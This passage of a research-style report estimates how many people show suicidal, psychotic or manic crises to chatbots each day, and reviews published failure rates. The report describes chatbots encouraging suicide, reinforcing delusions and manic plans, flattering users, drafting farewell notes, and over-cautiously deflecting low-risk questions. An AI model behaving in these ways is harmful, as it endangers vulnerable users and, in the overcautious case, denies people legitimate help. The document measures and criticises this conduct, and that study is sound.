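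Detection accuracy also varies by language. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models tended to do worse when prompted in languages other than English. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), several models marked all or nearly all calls as at risk. Their sensitivity was therefore almost 100%, but their specificity was near zero, which makes them useless for counting. Poor accuracy in one language can distort a worldwide total. If 5% of harmless conversations are in a language where the specificity is 95%, false alarms in that language alone equal about 0.25% of all conversations.

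Signs of a crisis can also be spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a later conversation may look harmless without the earlier ones. OpenAI now has a model write short safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious concern arises. These summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not psychosis or mania, even though a manic episode may be easiest to recognize from a week of increasingly grand plans. If OpenAI also used such summaries for counting, the share of users it reports as showing signs of crisis could rise without any more people being in crisis.

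Clinicians disagree about what counts as a crisis. McBain and colleagues' two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.65 on the simpler question of whether a conversation was about mental health at all. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had four experts sort 206 messages into crisis categories, and the kappa was 0.55. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another said it was not a crisis about half the time. The experts disagreed much less about suicidal ideation, so a count limited to suicide, psychosis and mania may avoid some of this disagreement. However, their categories did not separate suicidal intent from milder suicidal thoughts, and left out psychosis and mania.

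Verily's two clinicians agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99), probably because the simulated messages were so clear-cut. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), one rater labelled 18 of 94 messages as crises and the other labelled 26. On one safety check, an automated judge missed 15.4% of cases (two of 13) using one rater's labels and 5.6% (one of 18) using the other's, though both samples are small.

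More raters won't necessarily settle such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. They differed systematically because each had different views on risk, so averaging their ratings would not remove the differences. That study concerned responses, but judging whether a user is in crisis also requires deciding how much risk counts. A company should therefore publish the share of users in crisis under each reasonable reading of its definition.

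### How to sample for rare cases

The best way to avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere is to have people label conversations from the traffic being counted. Reading a simple random sample is inefficient, because if the true share is 0.15%, 2,000 conversations would contain only about three crises. With three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from 0.03% to 0.44%.

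Stratified sampling uses the classifier to decide where to look. Suppose a company has a million conversations, of which 1,500 show a crisis, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. It flags 6,193 conversations, including 1,200 of the crises, and leaves 300 crises among the 993,807 it does not flag. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 unflagged ones, both chosen at random, and then weight the results back:

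> estimated crises = all flagged × share confirmed among flagged conversations read + all unflagged × share found among unflagged conversations read

About 194 of the 1,000 flagged conversations will be real crises, which implies about 1,200 in the whole flagged group, give or take 150. The unflagged group is much harder to estimate. The reviewers have a 74% chance of finding no crises in their 1,000 unflagged conversations, in which case the estimated total would be about 1,200 and would miss the 300 crises in the unflagged group. If they find one, it counts as 994 crises, and the estimated total rises to nearly 2,200.

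If the reviewers found no crises in the unflagged sample and pooled their 2,000 labels without the weights, the classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, when the true figures are 80% and 99.5%. Reading only flagged conversations gives the positive predictive value but no information about missed crises.

When reviewers check a random sample of unflagged conversations and find no missed crises, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the share that contain one. If that share is p, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p of about 3 ÷ n, the upper limit at 95% confidence. After 1,000 reviews that find none, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations could still contain a missed crisis. In the example, that is nearly 3,000 conversations, ten times the true number.

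Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the classifier's results. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in each. Even with no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is reasonable for an app where 1% of conversations concern suicide or self-harm, but if crises made up 0.15% of conversations, it would be more than three times the share being measured. The automated judge also flagged all six cases, but with so few cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

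In the example of a million conversations, finding no crises in a random sample of 600 unflagged conversations would be even less reassuring. The classifier misses a fifth of all crises, but a sample of that size would contain no missed crises about five times in six.

Companies can improve on this by dividing the unflagged conversations further and reading more of those that the classifier nearly flagged. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. Clinicians at first checked conversations that the app's safety classifier had missed but the judge had flagged at least once. This produced too many false alarms for them to keep up with, so the researchers raised the threshold to three runs out of four. Checking near-misses finds borderline cases but not coded or indirect ones, which the classifier may rate as entirely harmless, so companies still need to review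 some unflagged conversations at random.

Reviewers would need to check 20,000 unflagged conversations and find no crises to show that missed crises make up no more than 0.015% of all unflagged conversations, a tenth of the share being measured. With the classifier in the example, they would instead find about six missed crises, enough to estimate its sensitivity roughly. At five minutes per conversation, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one clinician's working year, which a company with more than a billion weekly users could easily afford.

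## An estimate for one day, with its range

On an average day, roughly 630,000 people send ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal planning or intent, psychosis or mania. The true number could be as low as 100,000 or as high as 1.4 million. The estimate depends on the percentages of users showing these signs that OpenAI published in October 2025, and on a guess about how many days a week a person in crisis shows signs of it in their messages. Surveys lead to a similar total but a very different mix of crises, so the similar totals support the estimate less than they seem to.

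### From weekly shares to one day

The calculation starts from the "collective 1.2B weekly users" reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which may include people who use only the company's other products. If the 2025 shares still hold, 1.8 million people a week (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Multiplying these by d/7 gives a daily average, where d is the average number of days that week on which a flagged person shows signs.

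| d | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania | Either, with complete overlap | Either, with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257,000 | 120,000 | 257,000 | 377,000 |
| 2 | 514,000 | 240,000 | 514,000 | 754,000 |
| 3 | 771,000 | 360,000 | 771,000 | 1.13 million |

The last two columns are needed because OpenAI doesn't publish how many users appear in both categories.

By definition, d is at least 1. It is probably not much above 3, because people can show signs only on days when they open ChatGPT. If half of weekly users are active on a given day, the average user is active 3.5 days a week. People in crisis may use it more often, but for d to be well above 3, they would also have to bring up the crisis on most of those days. A reasonable middle guess is 2.

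### A check against message volume

By mid-2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports 2.6 billion. Either figure implies about 25 messages per user per week.

No newer message count appears to be public, and the evidence on whether people now send more is mixed. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. But Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users spent 6.4% less time in the app over the second half of 2025. If users still average 25 messages a week, then 1.2 billion weekly users send about 4.3 billion messages a day. By OpenAI's percentages, 2.1 million of those would show signs of suicidal ideation or intent (0.05%) and 430,000 would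 show signs of psychosis or mania (0.01%).

For psychosis or mania, if each person sends at least one flagged message on each day they are counted, at most 430,000 people can show signs on an average day, so d is at most about 3.6. Because OpenAI rounded its shares, this limit could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.8. At d = 2, each person sends an average of 1.8 flagged messages on a day when they show signs, which is believable.

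For suicide, the same division gives 4.2 messages per person at d = 2 and still gives 1.2 at d = 7, so it does not set an upper limit on d. Both figures are too high because OpenAI used a broader definition for its share of messages.

Message volume does allow an estimate for a broader group, people whose messages show suicidal thoughts of any kind. If each person sent one such message a day, the 2.1 million messages would come from 2.1 million people. At two messages each, they would come from about 1.1 million people, and at four, from about 540,000. The central figure here is 1.1 million because two messages per person is close to the 1.8 for psychosis or mania.

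### From surveys

The survey calculation multiplies daily users by the share of the population in crisis and by the selection factor. OpenAI does not appear to publish a daily user count, and online counts can mislead. The range of 480 to 840 million, with a middle value of 600 million, has better support than the 114.2 million daily active users listed by Click Vision. That figure is almost exactly 800 million divided by seven, and if the site calculated it that way, it assumes that each weekly user opens ChatGPT on only one day a week.

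| State | Share of the population on a given day | Selection factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.01%, 0.04%, 0.14% | 0.8, 1.3, 2 | 38,000 | 310,000 | 2.4 million |
| Any suicidal thoughts | 0.03%, 0.11%, 0.42% | 0.8, 1.3, 2 | 115,000 | 860,000 | 7.1 million |
| Active psychosis or mania | 0.14%, 0.24%, 0.45% | 0.5, 1, 2 | 340,000 | 1.4 million | 7.6 million |

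These are people who are in the given state and use ChatGPT that day, whatever they type. The shares for suicidal thoughts come from the 5.3% yearly rate among US adults and the same episode lengths used for suicide planning (one, seven and thirty days). The last row adds the shares for psychosis and mania, so it double-counts people who have both.

The low and high columns set every input to its extreme at once. If the errors are independent, this is unlikely to happen and they partly cancel. Combining them on a logarithmic scale then narrows the range to between 70,000 and 1.2 million for suicidal planning or intent, and to between 580,000 and 3.9 million for psychosis or mania.

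### The implied disclosure share

If both estimates are right, the log estimate divided by the survey estimate is the share of people in crisis whose messages show it. For psychosis or mania, this implied disclosure share is 8% at d = 1, 17% at d = 2 and 25% at d = 3, all of which are plausible.

Among people with suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT, the estimated share who show it to ChatGPT is 82% at d = 1, 165% at d = 2 and 247% at d = 3. A share can't exceed 100%, so at least one input behind the last two figures must be wrong.

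It would be surprising if even 82% of suicidal users disclosed a crisis on a single day. Bernaerts and colleagues cite two surveys of adults with past or present mental health conditions, in which 38% and 49% had ever used AI to talk about their mental health. The share among chatbot users could be higher, since some respondents may never have used a chatbot, but these figures count use at any time in the past.

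With seven-day episodes and a selection factor of 1.3, about 0.09% of weekly users should be in a suicidal crisis at some point in the week. OpenAI's figure for those who show signs of one is 0.15%, or 1.7 times as many. Neither number depends on d, so the conflict doesn't come from the guess about d.

Several errors could produce this excess:

- OpenAI's system may raise many false alarms, or count people who describe a past crisis or a plan they don't intend to carry out.
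- Crises may last longer than a week or come back more often. *Childhood exposure to interpersonal and animal-directed violence* reports that 37% of an online sample had suicidal thoughts in the past month and 24% in the past week. Isolated one-day episodes would make the monthly figure nearly four times the weekly one, but it is only about 1.5 times as high. That fits thoughts that last around a month or return often. However, the study attracted people at high risk, and it measured thoughts, not plans.
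- Suicidal people may use ChatGPT more than the selection factor allows. Age could add to this, since the Harvard Gazette reports that 18- to 25-year-olds send nearly half of adult users' messages. Someone who sends more messages has more chances to reveal a crisis.
- Survey respondents may hide their plans, or US rates may be too low for the rest of the world.

No single error has to be very large to produce a disclosure share of about 27%. Suppose half of OpenAI's flags are wrong, crises last about two weeks, and the selection factor is 2. At d = 2, the estimate from the logs would then be 257,000 people showing a suicidal crisis, and the estimate from the surveys would be 960,000 people in one, which gives that 27% share. If false alarms were the only error, about 85% of the flags would have to be wrong to produce a similar share.

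This is also why the similar totals are not very reassuring. They may be close only because two errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a quarter of people in crisis disclose it, the middle survey figures imply that about 440,000 people show signs on a given day, not far from the 630,000 in the logs. But more than 80% of the 440,000 would be psychotic or manic, while in OpenAI's figures suicidal signs are more common than psychotic or manic ones.

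### Low, central and high cases

The final estimates use the logs, because those at least count real users of the service. The strict definition covers suicidal planning or intent, psychosis and mania. The broad one adds people with milder or only implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The cases differ as follows:

- **Low:** d is 1, there are only 0.4 true cases for every flagged one, and the categories overlap completely.
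- **Central:** d is 2, OpenAI's shares are right, and the overlap is halfway between none and complete.
- **High:** d is 3, there are 1.25 true cases for every flagged one, and the categories don't overlap.

The ratios of 0.4 (with false alarms) and 1.25 (without) come from the earlier examples of a detector with 80% sensitivity. For the broad definition, the three cases assume that each person sends four, two or one message showing signs of suicidal thoughts per day.

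| People whose messages show it on one day | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, strict definition | 100,000 | 630,000 | 1.4 million |
| ChatGPT, broad definition | 210,000 | 1.2 million | 3.1 million |
| All large chatbots, strict definition | 130,000 | 950,000 | 2.8 million |
| All large chatbots, broad definition | 270,000 | 1.8 million | 6.3 million |

The figures for all large chatbots are those for ChatGPT multiplied by 1.25, 1.5 and 2. The lowest multiplier comes from OpenAI's claim about ChatGPT's share of the time people spend in AI apps. The highest comes from Apptopia, which puts ChatGPT's share of the world's daily chatbot users at close to half. Because some people use several apps, 2 is probably too high. In a poll that Epoch AI reports in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, about 35% of US registered voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used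 Gemini. Together, the two services reached 35% to 59% of voters, or 1 to 1.7 times as many as ChatGPT alone.

This scaling also assumes that people show signs of crisis to other chatbots as often as they do to ChatGPT, which could be badly wrong for companion apps.

These figures exclude people in crisis whose messages don't show it. Under the strict definition, the middle survey figures suggest that about 1.7 million ChatGPT users are in crisis on a given day, whether or not their messages show it.

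### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Estimate | Input changed | Range | Resulting daily count | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, strict definition | True cases per flagged case | 0.4 to 1.25 | 250,000 to 790,000 | 3.1 |
| Logs, strict definition | Days with signs per week (d) | 1 to 3 | 320,000 to 950,000 | 3 |
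| Logs, strict definition | Overlap between categories | Complete to none | 510,000 to 750,000 | 1.5 |
| Surveys, suicidal planning or intent | Length of a crisis | 1 to 30 days | 78,000 to 1.1 million | 14 |
| Surveys, suicidal planning or intent | Selection factor | 0.8 to 2 | 190,000 to 480,000 | 2.5 |
| Surveys, suicidal planning or intent | Daily users | 480 to 840 million | 250,000 to 440,000 | 1.8 |

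The length of a crisis affects the survey estimate far more than anything else, and nobody knows whether a typical suicidal crisis lasts a day or a month. Until that is known, an exact count of daily ChatGPT users would barely narrow the range. Predicting how many people show a crisis also requires the share who disclose it, which ranges from 10% to 50% and adds another factor of five to the uncertainty.

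In the log estimate, detection error and d matter about equally. Detection error takes more work to measure, but OpenAI could calculate d from the records behind its weekly shares by counting the days on which each flagged user showed signs.

### What others have estimated

Most outside estimates give only a weekly figure. Chatterjee multiplies 0.15% by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week, and warns that this depends on OpenAI's user count being accurate. The estimate is lower than 1.8 million only because the number of users has grown since then.

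The most ambitious attempt, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), covers whole years. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, they propose a method for judging whether a harm from AI is growing because the systems are getting worse or because more people use them. In their main case study, they try to estimate how many conversations with US users seeking support included a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found no public source with complete counts of either such conversations or the bad responses.

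They therefore built the numbers from partial sources. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that about 18% were American, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to each week's users gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

These are counts of user-weeks. Someone flagged in ten different weeks is counted ten times, but five such conversations in one week count only once. The 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a much narrower category than seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers used the same share throughout, so the threefold rise reflects only their estimate of user growth and can't show whether crises became more or less common among users.

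The harm estimate assumes that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. It applies the same rates to other chatbots, for a total of 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The rates come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on its test sets don't represent ordinary traffic, so both totals are probably too high for the number of conversations assumed.

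The method is better suited to trends, because an error that is the same in both years cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harm per conversation fell while total harm rose, and their model gives a 59% probability that use rose and harm per conversation fell. But a change in how well OpenAI's hard tests represent ordinary conversations would not cancel out.

Incident databases, which collect news reports of harm, are little help in estimating how many users are in crisis. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's database, the researchers found one matching case in 2024 and three in 2025. Nearly all of the 10,000 to 110,000 apparent instances of harm in a second database for 2025 came from two broad reports. One was about OpenAI's own statement on users with signs of suicidal ideation, so the database doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's figures.

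The framework's figure of 243 million weekly US users in December 2025 equals about seven in ten Americans of any age, which is probably too high because people who use several chatbots count more than once. Applying the 0.15% gives about 365,000 people that week, or 104,000 a day at d = 2 and 156,000 at d = 3. US survey rates with seven-day episodes give only about 130,000 Americans aged 12 and over in such a crisis on an average day. The d = 3 figure for chatbot users is therefore higher than the survey-based estimate for users and non-users combined.

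## How often chatbots respond badly to people in crisis

An estimated 630,000 people show signs of a crisis to ChatGPT on an average day, but no company appears to have published the share of real crisis conversations that its general-purpose chatbot handles badly. Researchers and companies have published many other failure rates, which range from 0.38% to 82%. Newer models do clearly better than older ones on the same tests, but much of that range comes from differences in what the testers counted as a failure and which conversations they chose.

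### What counts as a failure

These failures all appear in tests of chatbots, roughly from the most to the least serious:

- encouraging suicide or giving practical help with it;
- confirming a delusion, or cheering on a manic plan;
- helping with a farewell letter as if it were any other piece of writing;
- missing the signs and carrying on as normal;
- responding with concern but leaving out a helpline.

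A single percentage gives all bad responses the same weight. A chatbot that omits the helpline in 5% of crisis conversations has a higher failure rate than one that encourages suicide in 1%, but it is much safer.

Chatbots can also be too cautious. If a chatbot answers every message with a hotline number, people might stop telling it anything. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash, the mental health chatbot, and to several general-purpose models. When clinicians had rated a question as very low risk, Ash answered it directly about 5% of the time, while three GPT-5 models always did. The researchers acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

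Axios reports that newer models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour, for example by urging a user to seek support while still writing the suicide-related story the user asked for. Such a response would pass a test that checks only for encouragement to seek support but fail one that checks for harmful content.

Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, wrote in May that the industry had not agreed on what counts as an appropriate response to a mental health crisis, or even on how to identify suicidal thoughts.

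Clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement was due to chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of responses at random, they would agree 68% of the time. So when a company reports a failure rate of 8% or 9%, a different panel of clinicians could easily have found half or double that rate.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025

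In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on two sets of more than 1,000 conversations picked because they were likely to go wrong. According to an automated grader, the updated version followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of cases involving suicide or self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. It did so in 92% of cases involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, up from 27%.

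OpenAI also estimated that bad responses in live traffic had fallen by 65% in both areas, but it didn't publish the starting rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many failures. Readers can't work out the starting rate from the tests either. On the hard conversations about psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, which is larger than the estimated drop in live traffic. On suicide and self-harm, they fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, which is close to the live estimate.

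Even the same company's tests of the same two models give different results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a supplement to the document describing the model's safety tests, reports that the August version passed 87.4% of the cases involving intent to self-harm and the October version passed 93.3%. On this test, the failure rate roughly halved, from 12.6% to 6.7%.

Anthropic's figures from December 2025 show how much the failure rate depends on the kind of test. Anthropic tested its models with single messages, with longer conversations, and by having them continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled poorly. The table shows Anthropic's scores converted to failure rates.

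| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Longer conversations | 44% | 22% | 14% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 64% | 27% | 9% |

Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did best on single messages, with a failure rate of 0.7%. Opus 4.5 failed on 1.4% of single messages and ten times as often in longer conversations. Length explains only part of that difference, because Anthropic also used more demanding criteria for the longer conversations. The model had to ask clarifying questions where needed, offer resources without being overbearing, and avoid both refusing too much and revealing too much. The longer test also included situations of varying urgency, while the 1.4% covers only messages with clear risk.

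Both 1.4% and 14% are therefore correct answers to how often Opus 4.5 responds badly to suicidal users. The higher figure is probably more relevant to someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour, but it includes tactless responses that the lower one leaves out.

On flattery and on encouraging users' delusions, Anthropic's 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1. Anthropic published only this relative result for delusions, which, like OpenAI's 65%, shows improvement but not how many failures remain. In another test, Anthropic had the new models continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Some of the conversations may not have needed correcting, so Opus 4.5 did not necessarily fail in the other 90%. Anthropic attributes the difference between the models to a trade-off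 between warmth and pushback, since it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more.

### OpenAI's tests in 2026

Scores have not risen steadily since then. In tests OpenAI published with GPT-5.2, mental health scores ranged from 68.4% for the version of GPT-5.1 that reasons before answering to 99.5% for the faster version of GPT-5.2. The faster version of GPT-5.1 scored higher than the reasoning one, at 88.3%, so a user's chance of a bad response could depend on a setting they had chosen for other reasons.

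OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, reports tests in which another AI model plays a difficult user and adapts to the chatbot's replies. In the self-harm tests, 9.9% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers, violated OpenAI's policies, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI describes the change as statistically significant.

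Those are shares of messages, and the share of conversations with at least one failure would be higher. If each reply had a 9.9% chance of breaking the rules, independently of the others, about 65% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one failure. The true share is probably lower than 65%, because failures are likely to cluster in a few conversations.

For teenagers, OpenAI reported scores of 98.7% on difficult self-harm cases but only 80.8% on eating disorders. The standard for teenagers was stricter than the one for adults in some areas, including eating disorders.

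In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains on conversations in which the danger is apparent only from the conversation as a whole. These conversations matter for a daily count because chatbots are presumably most likely to miss people who only hint at suicide. OpenAI has also widened its tests beyond emergencies. It argues that most mental health tests use broad, preset criteria for success and so reveal little about the full range of conversations. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed the company's MentalHealthBench alongside simulated users.

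The failure rates above come from models that companies have since replaced. They are not reliable estimates for GPT-6.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, because even a small update can raise or lower a score by several points.

### Transluce's simulated conversations

Outsiders can compare companies only if they test every chatbot on the same cases. Transluce did this in August 2026 with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It simulated 157 users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and ran more than 50,000 conversations averaging about 20 messages each.

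Automated judges then checked each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, while the rest are more exploratory, such as helping with fiction that may be about the user's own suicide. Transluce's checks on the judges and the simulated users included comparisons with human labels and anonymised data on real conversations.

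In Transluce's simulated conversations, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models still reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is the strongest evidence that chatbots have improved, because Transluce tested old and new models on the same cases and no company graded its own work. The newest models vary so much that an average would describe few of them. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* adds that the Chinese models did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more often and directing users to other people less often.

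The sample size also matters when interpreting "almost never." If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. By the rule of three, the true rate could be almost 0.5% even if no cases appeared in 650 conversations. Four conversations with the same simulated user are also less informative than one with each of four different users.

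Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. This is harder to fix than open encouragement because novelists make the same requests, and a chatbot that refused them all would fail many people who are not in crisis. Transluce calls the fiction a grey area.

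A separate simulation also found that concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least common with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* that researchers at University College London, Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots. They combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the conversation, and each chatbot had three conversations per combination.

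Most outside researchers test models through developer interfaces, which let programmers send messages directly to a model. Ordinary users talk to the model through an app, where the company adds its own instructions and safeguards. Transluce tested both. The apps showed banners with crisis resources, which may well help but don't change what the chatbot has told someone about their delusion. Apart from the banners, Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps.

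Transluce could not make this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, because the companies had already removed them from their apps. Its estimate of 69% to 82% may therefore differ from the rate people experienced when those models were in everyday use.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The most useful count of failures in real conversations comes from the chatbot Ash. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. They define the end-to-end failure rate as the share of clinician-confirmed conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-injury in which the user got no crisis resources from either the chatbot or a banner. The banner depends on a separate classifier, so the chatbot and the classifier can each detect a crisis that the other misses.

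An automated judge checked every conversation four times and flagged 800 in total. Of those, 456 had already triggered the app's classifier. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of these 80. The three failures all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

The published rate of 0.38% is three divided by 800, which is not the rate that the researchers defined. The 800 include 264 conversations that clinicians judged to be false alarms and 456 that they didn't review. There are several ways to get closer to the definition:

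| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged conversations (the published rate) | 800 | 0.38% |
| Confirmed cases, plus all those the classifier caught | 536 | 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases only | 80 | 3.75% |

The second row is too low if some of the classifier's 456 detections were false alarms, and the third is too high because it leaves out every case the classifier caught. The rate among flagged cases is therefore between 0.56% and 3.75%, or 1.5 to 10 times the published figure.

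Clinicians found six cases in the random sample of 600 conversations, which suggests about 200 in the full 20,000. Three failures in 200 cases would be a rate of 1.5%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three failures and six cases.

Ash provided crisis resources in all six cases, but six cases are too few to measure reliably how it treats people in crisis. Even if it failed in 39% of such conversations, it would have a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

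The three failures also show the limits of the standard. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the very end. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't give a hotline. In the third, Ash calmed a user who had an urge to self-harm but didn't offer resources, and the user later left feedback that the urge had gone away. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days later. The audit counted this conversation as a failure, though many clinicians might be satisfied with the outcome. A bad response can also pass, because the chatbot only has to offer a hotline, whatever else it writes.

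Stamatis and colleagues list several limits of their audit. It covers suicide and self-injury but not delusions, mania or eating disorders. All the users had agreed to share their data and may differ from other users in their distress or trust in the app. A random sample of 600 can miss rare but serious failures, and the audit could not detect conversations that both the software and the clinicians missed. The researchers measured whether Ash responded safely, not whether users got better.

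Ash's rate cannot be used to estimate ChatGPT's either. Ash is designed for mental health, and people open it expecting to talk about how they feel, whereas a ChatGPT user may mention being suicidal in the middle of a request for help with a spreadsheet.

### Missed referrals and parental alerts

Parents who link their account to their teenager's ChatGPT account are meant to receive an alert in certain high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested these alerts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It also sent the same prompts to teen accounts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

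After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers thought necessary. OpenAI's 98.7% for teenagers on self-harm is the share of responses that didn't break its safety policies. A kind, harmless reply that didn't refer a teenager to help could pass OpenAI's test and still fail the institute's. The institute's figure also covers several mental health conditions, while OpenAI's covers only self-harm.

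Explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating set off no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on a long history than on how serious a message is.

According to 凤凰网, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work. Linking two accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, and most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and others had not, but that none produced a timely alert.

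The strength of the evidence depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If there were five and none produced an alert, the system could still send alerts up to 45% of the time. With 12 accounts, the limit would be 22%. Even these upper limits would be poor for explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, but the absence of alerts in so few accounts would not show that alerts never work on new accounts.

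A worried parent may link the accounts on the evening when a teenager is in danger, but by OpenAI's account the alerts might not work until the next morning.

### Why test failure rates cannot be multiplied by daily users

It is tempting to take a failure rate of 9% from OpenAI's tests, apply it to 630,000 people and conclude that 57,000 people in crisis get a bad response every day. The main problem is that testers choose hard cases on purpose. The live failure rate depends on how common each kind of conversation is:

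> live failure rate = sum, over every kind of crisis conversation, of (its share of crisis conversations × its failure rate)

Suppose that 90% of crisis conversations are straightforward and chatbots respond badly in 0.5% of them, while the other 10% are difficult and chatbots respond badly in 10% of them. The overall rate of bad responses in live use is then 0.45% + 1%, or 1.45%. A test made up only of difficult conversations would give 10%, nearly seven times the live rate. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published the real mix of straightforward and difficult conversations.

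Other tests that Stamatis and colleagues ran show how much the choice of cases matters. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses 29% of the time to ten prompts about suicide and self-harm written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It responded appropriately almost every time to another published set of plainly unsafe requests. Both tests used the same model through the developer interface.

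Simulated users are another source of error. Stamatis and colleagues cite research finding that language models playing users tend to be unrealistically agreeable. Simulated users also have no history with the chatbot, while a real user may have talked to it every night for months. Many of Transluce's simulated users were deliberately difficult, so making half of them easier would change its 2% to 36% range even if the chatbots stayed the same.

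Tests of a bare model also leave out the rest of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests run without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, and Anthropic tested Claude without the standing instructions it receives in the app. In principle, extra layers can help a great deal. If a model and a separate classifier each miss 10% of crises independently, only 1% of crises get past both. But if they miss the same crises, such as those expressed in coded language, the combined miss rate stays near 10%. Transluce's comparison suggests that, apart from banners, the apps add less protection than one might hope.

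Hard test cases push failure rates above the rate in real use, but short conversations with cooperative simulated users could push them below it. A test's failure rate is therefore not a safe upper limit on the rate in real use.

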